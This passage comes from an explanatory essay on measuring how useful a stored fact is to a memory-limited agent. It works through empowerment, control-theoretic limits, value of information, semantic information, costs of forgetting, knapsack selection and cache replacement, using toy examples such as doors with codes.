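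- with X1, 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9;
- with X2, 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6;
- with X3, the colour of the corridor, 0.5, the same as with no memory.

X1 is worth 0.4, X2 is worth 0.1 and X3 is worth nothing, so this measure separates facts that mutual information rated equally.

Guaranteed reach gives the same order. The agent can be sure of reaching eight rooms with X1, two with X2, and none with X3 or with no memory.

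To calculate empowerment, suppose the agent tries only the door it needs and stays in the corridor if that door doesn't open. With no memory, half its attempts end in the room it chose and half end in the corridor, where nothing shows which room it was aiming for. Its empowerment is therefore half of log₂ 10, or 1.66 bits. With X1, it can reliably choose among nine outcomes, the eight rooms and staying in the corridor, which gives log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits. Occasionally gambling on door 2 raises this to 3.25 bits. With X2, the best mixture of sure choices and gambles gives 2.27 bits. The colour again doesn't increase empowerment.

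### How the count of states changes the ranking

X1 scores higher because door 1 leads to more rooms, but that result depends on the choice to count each room as one target. Suppose each of the two rooms behind door 2 consists of ten cupboards, and each cupboard counts as a target. There are now 28 targets, eight behind door 1 and twenty behind door 2. The doors and codes haven't changed, but X2 now gives a success rate of 20/28 + (8/28) × 0.5 = 0.86, while X1 gives only 8/28 + (20/28) × 0.5 = 0.64.

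All three measures change their ranking:

| Memory | Guaranteed reach, rooms | Random target, rooms | Empowerment, rooms | Guaranteed reach, cupboards | Random target, cupboards | Empowerment, cupboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or X3 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.66 bits | 0 | 0.50 | 2.40 bits |
| X1 | 8 | 0.90 | 3.25 bits | 8 | 0.64 | 3.64 bits |
| X2 | 2 | 0.60 | 2.27 bits | 20 | 0.86 | 4.51 bits |
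| X1 and X2 | 10 | 1.00 | 3.46 bits | 28 | 1.00 | 4.86 bits |

When all targets are equally likely, the agent should store the code to the door with more states behind it. If a door leads to a fraction q of all the states, knowing its code gives a success rate of (1 + q)/2.

One way to settle the count is to include only the differences that the agent's own sensors register, as empowerment does. Klyubin and colleagues illustrate this with a grid containing a box that the agent can push. If the agent senses only its own position, its empowerment over five steps is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box. If it also senses the box, its empowerment rises to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because it can tell apart two walks that end in the same cell but leave the box in different places. By this standard, the cupboards count only if the agent can tell which one it is in.

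This makes the count definite, but it may not be the right one. A better camera could reverse the ranking of X1 and X2 even if the agent had no interest in cupboards. At least empowerment doesn't rise with detail the agent can't control. If every room contained a lamp that flickered at random, a sensor for the lamp would double the number of states but leave empowerment the same. Guaranteed reach would drop to zero, because the agent could never be sure whether the lamp would be on or off when it arrived.

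Other measures in bits have the same problem. *Measuring Optimization Power* measures an achievement by how unlikely a random pick would be to do as well, and it notes that this depends on how one measures the space of possibilities. Getting into a room behind door 1 counts as log₂(10/8) = 0.32 bits if we count rooms, and log₂(28/8) = 1.81 bits if we count cupboards. Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose comparing machines by their empowerment per joule of energy. They warn that the figures are not universal, and that a comparison is meaningful only if one states the level of detail, the time horizon and which energy costs are included.

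Random-target success makes the choice explicit, because someone has to specify p(t). If each room behind door 2 keeps its probability of 1/10 and its ten cupboards share that probability, X1 scores 0.9 again, and dividing the rooms more finely no longer changes the score. But the probabilities then have to come from something other than a count of states.

### How much observation can improve control

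Comparing facts in this way requires a new calculation for every world. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit that holds for all of them. They consider a system that starts in an uncertain state S. A controller takes an action A, and the system ends up in state S′. The measure of control is the fall in entropy from S to S′, since a controller that holds a system in one place leaves little uncertainty about where it is. The limit is

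H(S) − H(S′) ≤ B + I(S; A).

Here, I(S; A) is the information about the starting state that the controller uses in its action. B is the largest fall in entropy that a "blind" controller, which has no information about S, can achieve from any starting distribution. If an agent knows about S only through a memory of n bits, I(S; A) is at most n, so the agent can reduce entropy by at most B + n bits.

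*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, a guide to the theorem, compares B to the effect of earplugs, which block sound without measuring it. Noise-cancelling headphones do better because they measure the incoming sound and produce its inverse.

In Touchette and Lloyd's example, the system is one random bit, which the controller can leave alone or flip. A blind controller removes no entropy, because a random bit is still random after a flip, so B = 0. A controller that sees the bit can always turn it into 0, which removes 1 bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, it obtains 0.53 bits of information and removes 0.53 bits of entropy.

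The proof starts with the cases in which a sighted controller chooses a particular action a. In those cases, the controller acts exactly like a blind controller that always chooses a, except that the starting distribution is p(s | a), so the entropy can fall by at most B. Averaging over all actions gives H(S | A) − H(S′ | A) ≤ B. Since H(S′) is at least H(S′ | A), it follows that H(S′) ≥ H(S | A) − B. Subtracting both sides from H(S) gives the theorem, because H(S) − H(S | A) is I(S; A).

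The limit of one bit of control per observed bit applies only to the total, so a single observed bit can add more than one bit of control. In the guide's main example, a computer picks a random string of five bits and the agent enters a string of its own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The entropy of the output is 4.94 bits if the agent sees none of the string, 4.85 if it sees one bit, 2.83 if it sees four, and zero if it sees all five. The first bit therefore removes only 0.09 bits of entropy, while the fifth removes 2.83. The theorem still holds because B is 1 bit here and the agent removes 5 bits in total by seeing 5.

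*Proof Explained*, the sequel to the guide, points out that the comparison with a blind controller also needs care. It changes the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000. Suppose the agent has narrowed the computer's string down to two equally likely candidates. With one more bit of information, it knows which is right, and the entropy of the output is zero. Without that bit, it guesses wrong half the time, and the entropy is 1 + 0.5 × log₂ 31 = 3.48 bits. Two agents in the same situation can therefore differ by 3.48 bits in output entropy when one has a single extra bit of knowledge.

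This doesn't break the theorem, because B is the best result a blind agent can get across all starting distributions, not just the one the sighted agent faces. If the string is certain from the outset, a blind agent can start and finish with zero entropy, so B = 0. The sighted agent's entropy has fallen from 1 bit to zero, which is exactly what one bit of information allows.

### One bit that unlocks a thousand

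Wentworth's *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* asks a similar question but reaches a very different answer. In his setup, an agent receives a random goal, makes an observation and then acts. He defines the "bits of optimisation" as the most information the outcome can carry about the goal, which is close to empowerment with goals in place of action sequences. He conjectured that observing n more bits could add at most n bits of optimisation.

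Wentworth then disproved the conjecture himself, building on suggestions from a commenter, Yair Halberstadt. His counterexample is a channel that transmits a million-bit message only if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password. The channel carries a million bits if the sender knows the password, but only about a billionth of a bit on average if the sender has to guess. The two-door example is a smaller counterexample, since the single bit X1 raises the agent's empowerment from 1.66 to 3.25 bits.

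We can also reduce the password to one bit. Suppose a panel has 1,000 switches in random positions. The agent enters a code of 0 or 1 together with a position for every switch, and the switches move to those positions only if the code is right. An agent that has to guess the code controls about 500 bits on average, and an agent that knows it controls 1,000. With a million switches, knowing the code would add about half a million bits, so there is no upper limit on how much control a one-bit code can add.

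The panel also obeys Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, despite seeming to contradict it. An agent that wants every switch off removes 500 bits of entropy on average if it guesses the code and 1,000 if it knows it. The theorem allows up to 1,001 bits, because B is 1,000. A blind controller that always entered 0 could clear the whole panel if the code were certain to be 0. Touchette and Lloyd therefore count the panel's effect as something a blind controller could already produce, while Wentworth counts it as a gain from knowing the code.

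An agent choosing what to remember needs Wentworth's comparison. It doesn't know the code in advance, so it should estimate how much more it could do in its actual situation if it stored the code. Touchette and Lloyd's limit lets an observer infer how much information an agent used. If the agent removes more than B bits of entropy, it must have used at least as many bits of information as the excess.

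The code is this useful only to an agent that already knows how to use the panel. In a comment on *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, an essay on Wentworth's puzzle, a reader compared the password to the login for a rich player's account in an online game. The login may take only 40 bits, but someone who knew nothing about the game could do little with it.

The essay calculates how much other knowledge an agent needs in a world made of bits, where the laws are a list of instructions for swapping them. In a world of 1,024 bits, identifying one bit takes 10 bits. An instruction that swaps two bits if two others are both 1 must identify four bits, so it takes 40 bits to store. A list of 100 such instructions takes 4,000 bits, far more than the 100 bits it lets an agent control. But if the instructions follow a regular pattern, the agent can store one of them and the number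 of repetitions, which takes about 47 bits. One bit can therefore unlock many others using little memory in total, but only in a world whose laws are regular and happen to include something like a lock.

### Small differences and large effects

Measured in bits, the difference between two scratches on a table counts as much as the difference between an intact house and a burnt one. *Rationalists are missing a core piece for agent-like structure* raises this as an objection to describing agents in terms of information. In its example, a video of moving cubes, a few numbers describe how the cubes move, while the scratches and the lighting may contain far more information. A model that keeps as much information as possible would fill its memory with details of the scratches, even though a scratch displaces only a tiny fraction of a cube's mass. The essay suggests that a model should track something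 like energy instead.

Empowerment partly avoids the problem because it leaves out scratches that the agent can't affect. One commenter argued that people learn how cubes behave by stacking them and knocking them over, not just by watching. The essay's author replied that handling the cubes also leaves new scratches, and this counts against empowerment. Suppose a robot could push a cube into one of four corners or scratch one of 1,024 patterns into its side. The choice of corner is worth 2 bits, and the choice of pattern is worth 10. If the robot had room to remember the location of only one tool, empowerment would favour the needle it uses for scratching.

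Energy would be a poor replacement, though. Another commenter pointed out that the oceans contain an enormous amount of energy, but almost none of it is usable. Tiny physical differences can also have large effects, as when a signature transfers ownership of a house.

A better reply to the objection is to look further ahead. A fire or a signature changes what an agent can do for years, while most scratches change nothing else. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating a predator in their maze this way. Once the predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect, so empowerment falls to zero. Knowing where the predator is is therefore highly valuable, because everything the agent could do later depends on it.

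A longer horizon doesn't fully solve the problem because scratches last too, so each of the 1,024 patterns still counts as a separate outcome years later. To keep the patterns from outweighing the corners, someone has to weight the states differently. Random-target success allows this through p(t), but empowerment has no term for such weights.

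## Measuring usefulness by what forgetting would cost

An agent can also judge a fact by working out how it would manage without it. The *cost of forgetting* an item is the fall in what the agent can achieve when it loses the item and then acts as well as it can with what remains. If V(M) is the best result the agent can expect with memory M, the cost of forgetting F is

C(F) = V(M) − V(M without F).

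V can be success on random targets, empowerment, money or length of life. Whoever chooses V can therefore give more weight to which corner a cube is in than to the scratches on its side.

In the two-door example, the loss from forgetting each fact equals the gain from adding it to an empty memory: 0.4 for X1, 0.1 for X2 and nothing for the colour of the corridor. The loss and gain match because each target requires only one code. When facts complement each other or overlap, the two calculations can give very different results.

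### The value of information

Decision theorists usually start from the gain. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the classic treatment of the *value of information*, which is the most a decision-maker should pay to learn something before deciding. If X is the unknown fact, a is an action and U is the result in money, the value is

Σ_x p(x) · max_a E[U | a, x] − max_a E[U | a].

The first term is the average result when the decision-maker picks the best action for each possible x. The second is the result of the best single action chosen without knowing x.

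Suppose you own a share that will be worth £120 or £60 tomorrow, with equal probability, and you can sell it today for £80. Without more information you should keep it, because it will be worth £90 on average. If you knew tomorrow's price, you would keep the share before a rise and sell it before a fall, for an average of £100. The information is therefore worth £10. If today's price were £50, you would keep the share whatever you learned, so the information would be worth nothing.

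The average loss from forgetting a fact equals the fact's value of information if everything else the agent knows stays the same and the average covers every value the fact might have had. But an agent choosing what to keep has usually seen the fact already, and the loss for that particular value can differ from the average. Suppose a door code is 0 in nine buildings out of ten and 1 in the rest. An agent that forgets the code will try 0, which lowers its chance of getting in by 0.1 on average. Forgetting does no harm if the code is 0 but guarantees failure if it is 1. The agent can therefore save space by writing down only the codes that are 1, provided it treats a missing note as a 0.

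### Scrambling what a system knows

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, apply a similar subtraction to any physical system, including those that make no decisions. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. To measure it, a researcher takes four steps:

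1. Choose a system, an environment, a period of time and a measure of *viability*, which is how well the system has maintained itself by the end of the period.
2. Scramble the correlation between the two. If the system starts in state x and the environment in state y with probability p(x, y), replace this with p(x)p(y). Each part keeps its own distribution, and the laws governing what happens next stay the same.
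3. Run both versions forward and compare the system's viability at the end.
4. Repeat with partial scramblings to find the least information that leaves viability unchanged.

One of their examples is a population of birds that have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If someone moves each bird to a random forest, its memory no longer matches its surroundings, and it is more likely to starve over the next year. Moving rocks between fields barely changes how many crumble within a year. A hurricane moved to a different patch of equally warm ocean also does about as well over the next hour.

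Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability as the negative of the system's entropy. Only a tiny share of the possible arrangements of a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so if its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead. A system with low entropy isn't necessarily alive, though, because it may reliably end up in one particular dead state. They acknowledge this weakness and suggest using the probability of being in a viable state instead, when someone can specify which states are viable.

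The partial scramblings show which information matters. Each one uses a function φ to sort the states of the environment into groups, and makes the system's initial state depend only on the group. This leaves the system with I(X; φ(Y)) bits of information about the environment. Trying every φ gives a curve of the highest viability at each amount of information. The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount at which viability is as high as it was before scrambling. For example, a system might have 1,001 bits of information about its environment, including one that indicates which of two places contains food. If the other 1,000 make no difference to its survival, it has one bit of semantic information.

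Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulate an agent in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, knows where the food is and eats it as soon as it comes within one location of it. The food is equally likely to be in any location, so the agent starts with log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits about where it is. If the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving, so it can lose the distinctions among those three and do just as well. This leaves three groups with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, and an entropy of 1.37 bits. About 59% of what the agent knows is therefore semantic information.

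### What a system uses and what it could use

Scrambling doesn't change the system's behaviour rules, whereas the cost of forgetting assumes that the agent adapts. The food-seeker needs 1.37 bits because it always moves towards the target in its memory, but the task requires less. A redesigned agent could manage with one binary digit, 0 for "go left" and 1 for "go right", because it only needs a direction when the food is at one of the ends. Otherwise, it has already eaten.

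Scrambling can also exaggerate the harm from forgetting. Suppose a robot has to fetch a tool from one of four shelves and has time to search only one. It could instead ask a clerk, who produces the tool in time on six days out of ten. A robot that remembers the shelf always succeeds. If its memory is scrambled without its detecting the change, it goes to a random shelf, and its success rate falls by 0.75. If it can detect that the memory is missing, it asks the clerk, and its success rate falls by only 0.4. Scrambling understates a fact's usefulness when the agent's policy ignores the fact, because scrambling it then changes nothing, even though a better policy would use it.

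Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can be negative. They describe a mutant bacterium that senses the direction of food but swims away from it, so scrambling its information would help it survive. The loss from forgetting, measured after the agent adapts, is never negative. That loss is the right measure for choosing what a memory should keep if the agent can change its policy. If its policy is fixed, as it may be in a simple organism, scrambling better predicts the effect of forgetting.

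They also compare the benefit of information with the energy needed to acquire it. At room temperature, acquiring one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and there is time to visit only one, one bit about its location yields half a million extra joules on average. The food-seeker's information adds 22.1 bits of viability for 2.32 bits of knowledge, a ratio of about 9.5. When memory is scarce, such a ratio is more informative than the total benefit, but it averages over all the bits, and some may be far more useful than others.

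### A forager with a failing sensor

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, measured how the value of a bit changes as an agent acquires more. Their simulated forager moves at constant speed and burns fuel. When it senses food within a distance R, it turns towards the food and keeps that heading until it has eaten, so the heading works as a very small memory. It can collect any food within a shorter distance r. The paper defines viability as the forager's expected lifetime.

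The researchers added a random error to the heading. At noise level η, the error is equally likely to be any angle up to 180° × η on either side, which leaves the forager with log₂(1/η) bits about the direction of the food. They simulated 10,000 lifetimes at each of 200 noise levels.

Small errors made almost no difference, because the forager still passed close enough to collect the food. A forager that is off course by an angle θ passes within R sin θ of food at distance R, so it always collects the food if R sin θ is at most r. If it can sense food twice as far away as it can collect it, it can tolerate an error of 30°, which corresponds to η = 1/6, or log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. If it can sense food ten times as far away, it needs about 5 bits. With fewer bits than it needs, the forager starts to miss food, and its expected lifetime falls sharply.

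The bits therefore differ greatly in value. The first few help little, since a forager with a very rough idea of the direction still misses most of its targets. Bits near the threshold add the most to its lifetime, and any beyond it only prevent slight detours. The threshold stayed the same when Sowinski and colleagues changed the forager's speed or search pattern, because it depends only on the ratio of r to R.

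The threshold shows how much information the forager can use, but the harm from losing that information depends on how plentiful food is. A forager with no sense of direction still bumps into food by chance. It finds more food when it moves faster, and at some speed v* it finds food as quickly as it burns fuel. At half that speed, it lives on average twice as long as its initial fuel would last. As its speed approaches v*, its expected lifetime grows without limit, and knowing the direction of food hardly matters.

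### Why separate costs do not add up

How much an agent loses by forgetting one fact depends on what else it remembers. Facts therefore don't have fixed values that would let the agent fill its memory by taking the most valuable ones first. Oldham, in *A Value for Information*, looked for such values in military intelligence. He asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or the exact number of interceptors meant to shoot such missiles down, because the answer affects which collection systems to buy.

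Suppose the agent in the two-door example has stored X1 twice. Deleting either copy causes no loss, because the other remains, but deleting both causes a loss of 0.4. If the agent calculated the loss for every item before deleting any, then deleted all the items with a loss of zero, it would delete both copies. It therefore has to recalculate the losses after each deletion. Kolchinsky and Wolpert encounter the same problem when a system knows of several food sources but has time to reach only one. Several partial scramblings then preserve its viability equally well, and each keeps information about a different source.

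A spare copy has some value if memory is unreliable. If a fault wipes each copy with probability 0.1, independently of the other, keeping a second copy cuts the chance of losing the information from 0.1 to 0.01. The expected loss falls from 0.04 to 0.004, so the second copy is worth 0.036. The agent should still use that space for X2, which is worth about 0.1.

Facts can overlap without being copies. Suppose the agent stores two codes, X1 and X2, and a note of whether they are equal. It can work out any one of these from the other two, so forgetting just one doesn't lower its success rate. Forgetting X2 and the note lowers the success rate by 0.1, and forgetting X1 and the note lowers it by 0.4. Forgetting both codes lowers it by 0.5, because the note is useless by itself.

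Other facts are useful mainly in combination. Suppose an agent has a single attempt to open a door with a two-bit code. It succeeds with probability 1 if it knows both digits, 1/2 if it knows one and 1/4 if it knows neither. Forgetting either digit alone lowers the probability by 1/2, so the two separate losses add up to 1, but forgetting both lowers it by only 3/4. If the agent starts with an empty memory, learning the first digit adds 1/4 and learning the second adds 1/2. This gap widens with longer codes. For a ten-bit code, the first digit adds less than 0.001 to the probability of success, and the last adds 0.5.

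This can lead an agent to keep the wrong facts. Suppose a vault with a two-bit code contains £100, a cupboard with a one-bit code contains £80, and the agent has one attempt at each. If it knows all three digits, forgetting a vault digit costs £50 and forgetting the cupboard digit costs £40. The vault digits look more valuable, but if the agent has room for only one digit, it should keep the cupboard's:

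| Digits stored | Expected winnings |
|---|---|
| None | £65 |
| One vault digit | £90 |
| The cupboard digit | £105 |
| One vault digit and the cupboard digit | £130 |
| Both vault digits | £140 |
| All three | £180 |

With room for two digits, the agent should keep both vault digits and drop the cupboard digit, even though the cupboard digit is the best one to keep alone. An agent that added one digit at a time and never reconsidered would end up with £130 instead of £140, so agents have to compare whole sets of facts.

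### Facts the agent can look up again

Forgetting a fact does much less harm if the agent can get it back. The harm is then the effort of recovering the fact, or the harm of doing without it if that is smaller. Many people no longer memorise phone numbers, because their phones store them.

Being able to recover a forgotten fact can change which fact an agent should keep. Suppose the code to door 1 is written on a wall at the far end of the corridor, but the code to door 2 is not. The walk drains the agent's battery, and one time in ten the agent then fails to reach its target. An agent that forgets X1 makes the walk only when its target is behind door 1, so forgetting X1 lowers its success rate by 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. Forgetting X2 still lowers it by 0.1. An agent with one bit of memory should now store X2, which gives it a success rate of 0.92 instead of the 0.9 it would get by storing X1,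 even though door 1 leads to four times as many rooms.

The agent also has to remember that the code is on the wall. If that reminder took as much memory as the code, the agent would save nothing, but a single reminder can point to a whole library. The code also has to stay on the wall. Suppose someone paints over it with probability q, and the agent would see this before setting out. The expected loss from forgetting X1 is then 0.08(1 − q) + 0.4q. If q is greater than 1/16, this loss exceeds 0.1 and the agent should store X1 after all.

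### Average and worst-case costs

The costs so far have been averages over the targets the agent might receive. A cautious designer might instead consider the target on which the agent does worst. In the two-door example, forgetting either code lowers the success rate on the worst target from 1 to 0.5, so both codes have the same worst-case cost. If the agent has only one bit of memory, its worst-case success rate is the same whether it stores X1, X2 or the colour of the corridor, so this measure can't rank the three.

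An average accounts for rare disasters if the stakes are set correctly, though people often turn to the worst case because they worry that it doesn't. Suppose forgetting a drug allergy has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing someone this year, and that person would otherwise live another 15,000 days. The average loss is 15 days of life. Forgetting a Wi-Fi password that takes five minutes to look up each month wastes one hour over the same year. A median would miss the danger, because forgetting the allergy has no effect in most years. Sowinski and colleagues found the same threshold with the median lifetime as with the mean, but their forager faces no rare hazard of this kind.

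The average is still only as accurate as the probabilities used to compute it, and people may have little idea how likely a rare event is. Worst-case reasoning avoids probabilities, but someone has to decide which cases to consider. If they include every conceivable mishap, forgetting almost any fact is fatal in some case, so almost all facts rank equally. A reasonable compromise is to keep the facts that guard against plausible fatal mistakes and rank the rest by the average loss from forgetting them.

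### One sentence after a catastrophe

In *Atoms in Motion*, a lecture to Caltech students in September 1961, the physicist Richard Feynman posed the problem of limited memory on the scale of a civilisation. He asked which sentence would contain the most information in the fewest words if a catastrophe destroyed all scientific knowledge and only one sentence could reach the next generations. He chose the atomic hypothesis, that all things consist of atoms, little particles in perpetual motion that attract each other when they are some distance apart and repel when squeezed together.

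Feynman counts information per word, which is open to the same objection as mutual information generally, since a list of random measurements could contain more bits. His lecture suggests that he had a better measure in mind, which is how much a reader could work out from the sentence. If heat is the motion of atoms, strong heating should make them fly apart, as when water turns to steam. Gas atoms bouncing off a piston should push it outwards, and twice as many atoms at the same temperature should push about twice as hard. A piston moving inwards should speed the atoms up, so compressing a gas should make it hotter.

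Feynman says this takes only "a little imagination and thinking", but he adds facts that are not in the sentence. For example, he says that heat is motion, and that ice shrinks when it melts because the water molecules in ice have an open arrangement. Earlier in the lecture, he tells his students that they can't learn physics from a page of basic laws, partly because they would need training to know what the words mean. Survivors without that training might get far less out of his sentence than he does.

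Feynman's answer, the atomic hypothesis, is a poor choice for immediate use. Survivors could boil water without knowing why it turns to steam, and a sentence telling them to boil it before drinking would save more lives in the first year. Berkeley Science Review's *The Most Important Sentence* (2015) interprets his question as which statement would let later generations rebuild science, and his answer is much stronger on that reading.

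Estimating what survivors would lose by forgetting a sentence helps to compare the two kinds. The catastrophe destroys the books but not the world they describe, so survivors can rediscover what they have lost. Losing a sentence therefore means missing its benefits until then. Suppose a health rule brings a benefit of 10 units a year from the start, and survivors would otherwise discover it after 50 years. Saving it is worth 500 units. Suppose a scientific principle brings nothing for a century and 20 units a year after that, and without the sentence those benefits would begin 200 years later. Saving the principle is worth 4,000 units, but it doesn't overtake the health rule until year 125. These totals also leave out another reason to save the health rule, which is that nobody will rebuild anything if nobody survives the first winter.

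History gives some reason to doubt that the atomic hypothesis would save so much time. Greek philosophers proposed atoms in the fifth century BC, and more than 2,000 years passed before chemists made much use of the idea. Engineers were building steam engines about a century before John Dalton published his atomic theory. In Feynman's defence, the Greeks could not have known that their guess was right, whereas survivors who trusted his sentence would know which of many guesses to pursue. His lecture shows that the sentence explains a great deal, but not how much longer survivors would take without it. A sentence about method, such as his own principle that experiment is the only test of scientific truth, might do better because it would help them recover every other law.

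The blog post *Feynman's Sentence* (Do the Math, 2026) criticises the answer as the product of a narrow, modern way of thinking. Its author had earlier proposed a sentence along the lines of "Treat nature at least as well as we treat ourselves", and would now go further. The earlier sentence scores badly if the goal is to rebuild physics, but might score well if the goal is a lasting society, provided its readers obeyed it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what V should measure.

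### Counting changes to memory

Peterson and Verstynen (2022), in *Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma*, value information without using a V at all. In their preprint, the value E of an observation depends entirely on how much it changes memory. They represent memory as a list of numbers, such as the firing rates of a group of neurons, and lay down four axioms:

- E varies continuously with the change in memory.
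- E is at its minimum if every number in memory changes by the same amount, because such a change doesn't single anything out.
- E is never negative, even if learning something later has bad consequences.
- If the same observation keeps recurring, E eventually falls below a small threshold, which they compare to boredom.

The first axiom implies that an observation that leaves memory unchanged has no value, so repeating a fact to an agent that already has it is worthless. Measuring usefulness by forgetting gives the same result, because losing a duplicate does no harm. In other cases the two measures can differ completely. Learning the colour of the corridor can change memory as much as learning the code to door 1, and a page of wallpaper patterns can change it far more than a one-bit code that controls a thousand switches. If memory consists of a single number, the second axiom gives every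 observation the minimum value, because all of memory changes by the same amount.

Peterson and Verstynen designed E for deciding what to explore when an agent can't yet tell what will prove useful. Another version of the preprint describes exploration as a search for any new information, with no particular goal. They argue that exploring an uncertain world with a specific goal always involves some regret. Their agent explores when it expects to gain more from information than from reward, and otherwise seeks reward. They tested it on simulated gambling machines with unknown payouts, where it matched and sometimes beat strategies that explore for the sake of reward, though most of its gains were small. Its advantage was much larger in a task where a misleading early drop in payouts left the other strategies little better than chance.

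These results support curiosity as a way of gathering information, but they don't show that an agent should keep whatever changed its memory most. Once the robot vacuum has learned that the hall lamp flickers at random, further flashes barely change its estimate, and boredom makes it look elsewhere. But the estimate is already in memory, and how much it changed the memory when it was learned doesn't show whether the robot should delete it to make room for the number of the dirty room. To decide that, the robot has to compare what it could still do without the estimate with what it could still do without the room number.

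## Finding the best contents for n bits

Comparing whole sets of facts is only part of filling a small memory, because the agent also has to decide how it will use what it stores. Let h be everything the agent has seen, f the rule that writes h into memory, g the goal that arrives later, and π the policy. The agent then has to find

V*(n) = max over f and π of Σ p(h) p(g) · U(h, g, f, π),

where f may take at most 2^n different values, and U is how well the agent does at goal g after history h. Someone still has to supply U and the probabilities of the goals.

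The two-door example has only 256 writing rules, so the agent could try them all. With ten fair bits to summarise and three bits of memory, there are 8^1,024 rules, a number with 925 digits. Larger problems therefore need a method that doesn't try every rule.

### Choosing whole facts

In the simplest version of the problem, memory holds only copies of facts. Fact i takes up s_i bits and adds v_i to what the agent can achieve. If the value of a set of facts is the sum of their individual values, the agent has to pick the set with the highest total value that fits in n bits. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem.

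Taking the facts with the most value per bit first doesn't always give the best selection. Suppose the agent has ten bits of memory, one six-bit fact worth 0.3 and two five-bit facts worth 0.2 each. It would take the six-bit fact, have no room for either of the others, and score 0.3 instead of 0.4. To limit the loss, when a fact doesn't fit, the agent can compare it with everything packed so far and keep whichever is worth more. As long as every fact would fit on its own, this achieves at least half of the best possible value. The packed facts and the one that didn't fit have the most value per bit and would more than fill the memory, so together they are worth at least as much as any selection that fits, and the option the agent keeps is worth at least half of that total.

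The agent can also find the exact answer by filling in a table. Let B_i(b) be the best value it can get from the first i facts with b bits. Then

B_i(b) = max{B_{i−1}(b), v_i + B_{i−1}(b − s_i)},

because the agent either leaves out fact i or keeps it and has s_i fewer bits for the rest. With 1,000 facts and 10,000 bits, the table has ten million entries, which a laptop can fill in seconds. Textbooks list the knapsack problem among the hard ones, but it is hard only when the sizes are astronomically large numbers, and an agent's facts have to fit into memory it really has.

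The choice is harder when facts overlap. Suppose a robot has room for two of three maps. The northern map covers rooms 1 to 3, the southern map rooms 4 to 6, and the central map rooms 2 to 5. If the robot always adds the most useful map next (a *greedy* choice), it takes the central map and then one of the others, covering five rooms in total. The northern and southern maps together would have covered all six.

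Greedy choice can't do much worse than this if facts have *diminishing returns*, meaning that a fact x never adds more to a larger memory than to a smaller one:

V(A ∪ {x}) − V(A) ≥ V(B ∪ {x}) − V(B) whenever B contains A.

George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that, with diminishing returns and facts of equal size, greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the best possible gain. If there is room for k facts, adding all k facts of the best set at any step would close the gap between the agent's current score and the best possible score. By diminishing returns, the gains from adding each of those facts alone sum to at least the whole gap, so at least one of them closes 1/k of it or more, and the greedy choice gains at least as much. After k steps, at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the original gap remains, which is never more than 37%. For two maps the guarantee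 is 75%, and the robot got 83%.

The guarantee fails for complementary facts, such as the digits of a vault code, because each one adds more value when the others are already stored. Suppose a vault with a ten-bit code holds £1,000, ten cupboards with one-bit codes hold £4 each, and the agent has one attempt at each lock. The first vault digit adds £0.98 to the agent's expected winnings and a cupboard code adds £2, so a greedy agent with ten bits of memory stores all ten cupboard codes and gains £20. Storing the vault code would have gained £999. The agent can avoid this mistake by treating the vault code as a single ten-bit fact, but it must know which facts to group, and a thousand facts have 2^1,000 possible combinations.

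### Deciding what to discard next

Memory often fills up while new items are still arriving. A computer's cache is a small, fast store that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. When it is full, each new item has to replace an old one. In 1966, László Belady analysed which item to replace. The best choice is the one whose next use is furthest in the future.

Suppose a robot can hold two floor plans and has to download any other plan it needs. It visits the hall, the kitchen and the bedroom in that order, three times over. A common rule discards the plan that has gone unused for longest, but here that is always the plan the robot needs next, so the robot has to download a plan on all nine visits. With Belady's rule, it makes only six downloads. When it first downloads the bedroom plan, for example, it discards the kitchen plan and keeps the hall plan, because it is about to return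 to the hall.

The robot can follow Belady's rule only if it knows its future route. Without that knowledge, any fixed rule can do badly, because each request may be for the item the robot has just discarded. Daniel Sleator and Robert Tarjan showed in 1985 that a cache with room for k items can need k times as many downloads as it would under Belady's rule. Engineers therefore use Belady's rule mostly in hindsight, to see how much better a cache could have done.

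Belady's rule also assumes that all items are the same size and equally hard to replace. If the kitchen plan takes an hour to download and the others take a second, the robot should keep the kitchen plan even if it needs the others sooner.

### Storing a comparison instead of a fact

A memory can hold any function of the facts, including copies of them. In the two-door example, the agent could use its one bit to record whether the codes X1 and X2 are equal. This bit alone is useless if the agent always goes straight to the door it needs, as in the calculations so far. But the agent has one attempt at each door, so it can first test a code on the door it doesn't need.

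Suppose the target is behind door 1. The agent first enters 0 at door 2, which opens only if X2 is 0, so the agent learns X2 either way. The stored bit records whether X1 and X2 are equal, so the agent can now work out X1 and enter the right code at door 1. If the target is behind door 2, it tests door 1 first. With this method the agent reaches all ten rooms with probability 1, whereas storing X1 gives a success rate of 0.9. The agent never needs a second bit for the codes, because after the test it can overwrite the comparison with the code it has worked out.

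Only two of the 256 rules achieve this when the agent can no longer see the corridor's colour. One stores 1 when the codes are equal and 0 when they differ, and the other does the reverse. The stored bit has no mutual information with X1 alone or with X2 alone, so a search that scored each rule by its information about each code separately would discard the best rules.

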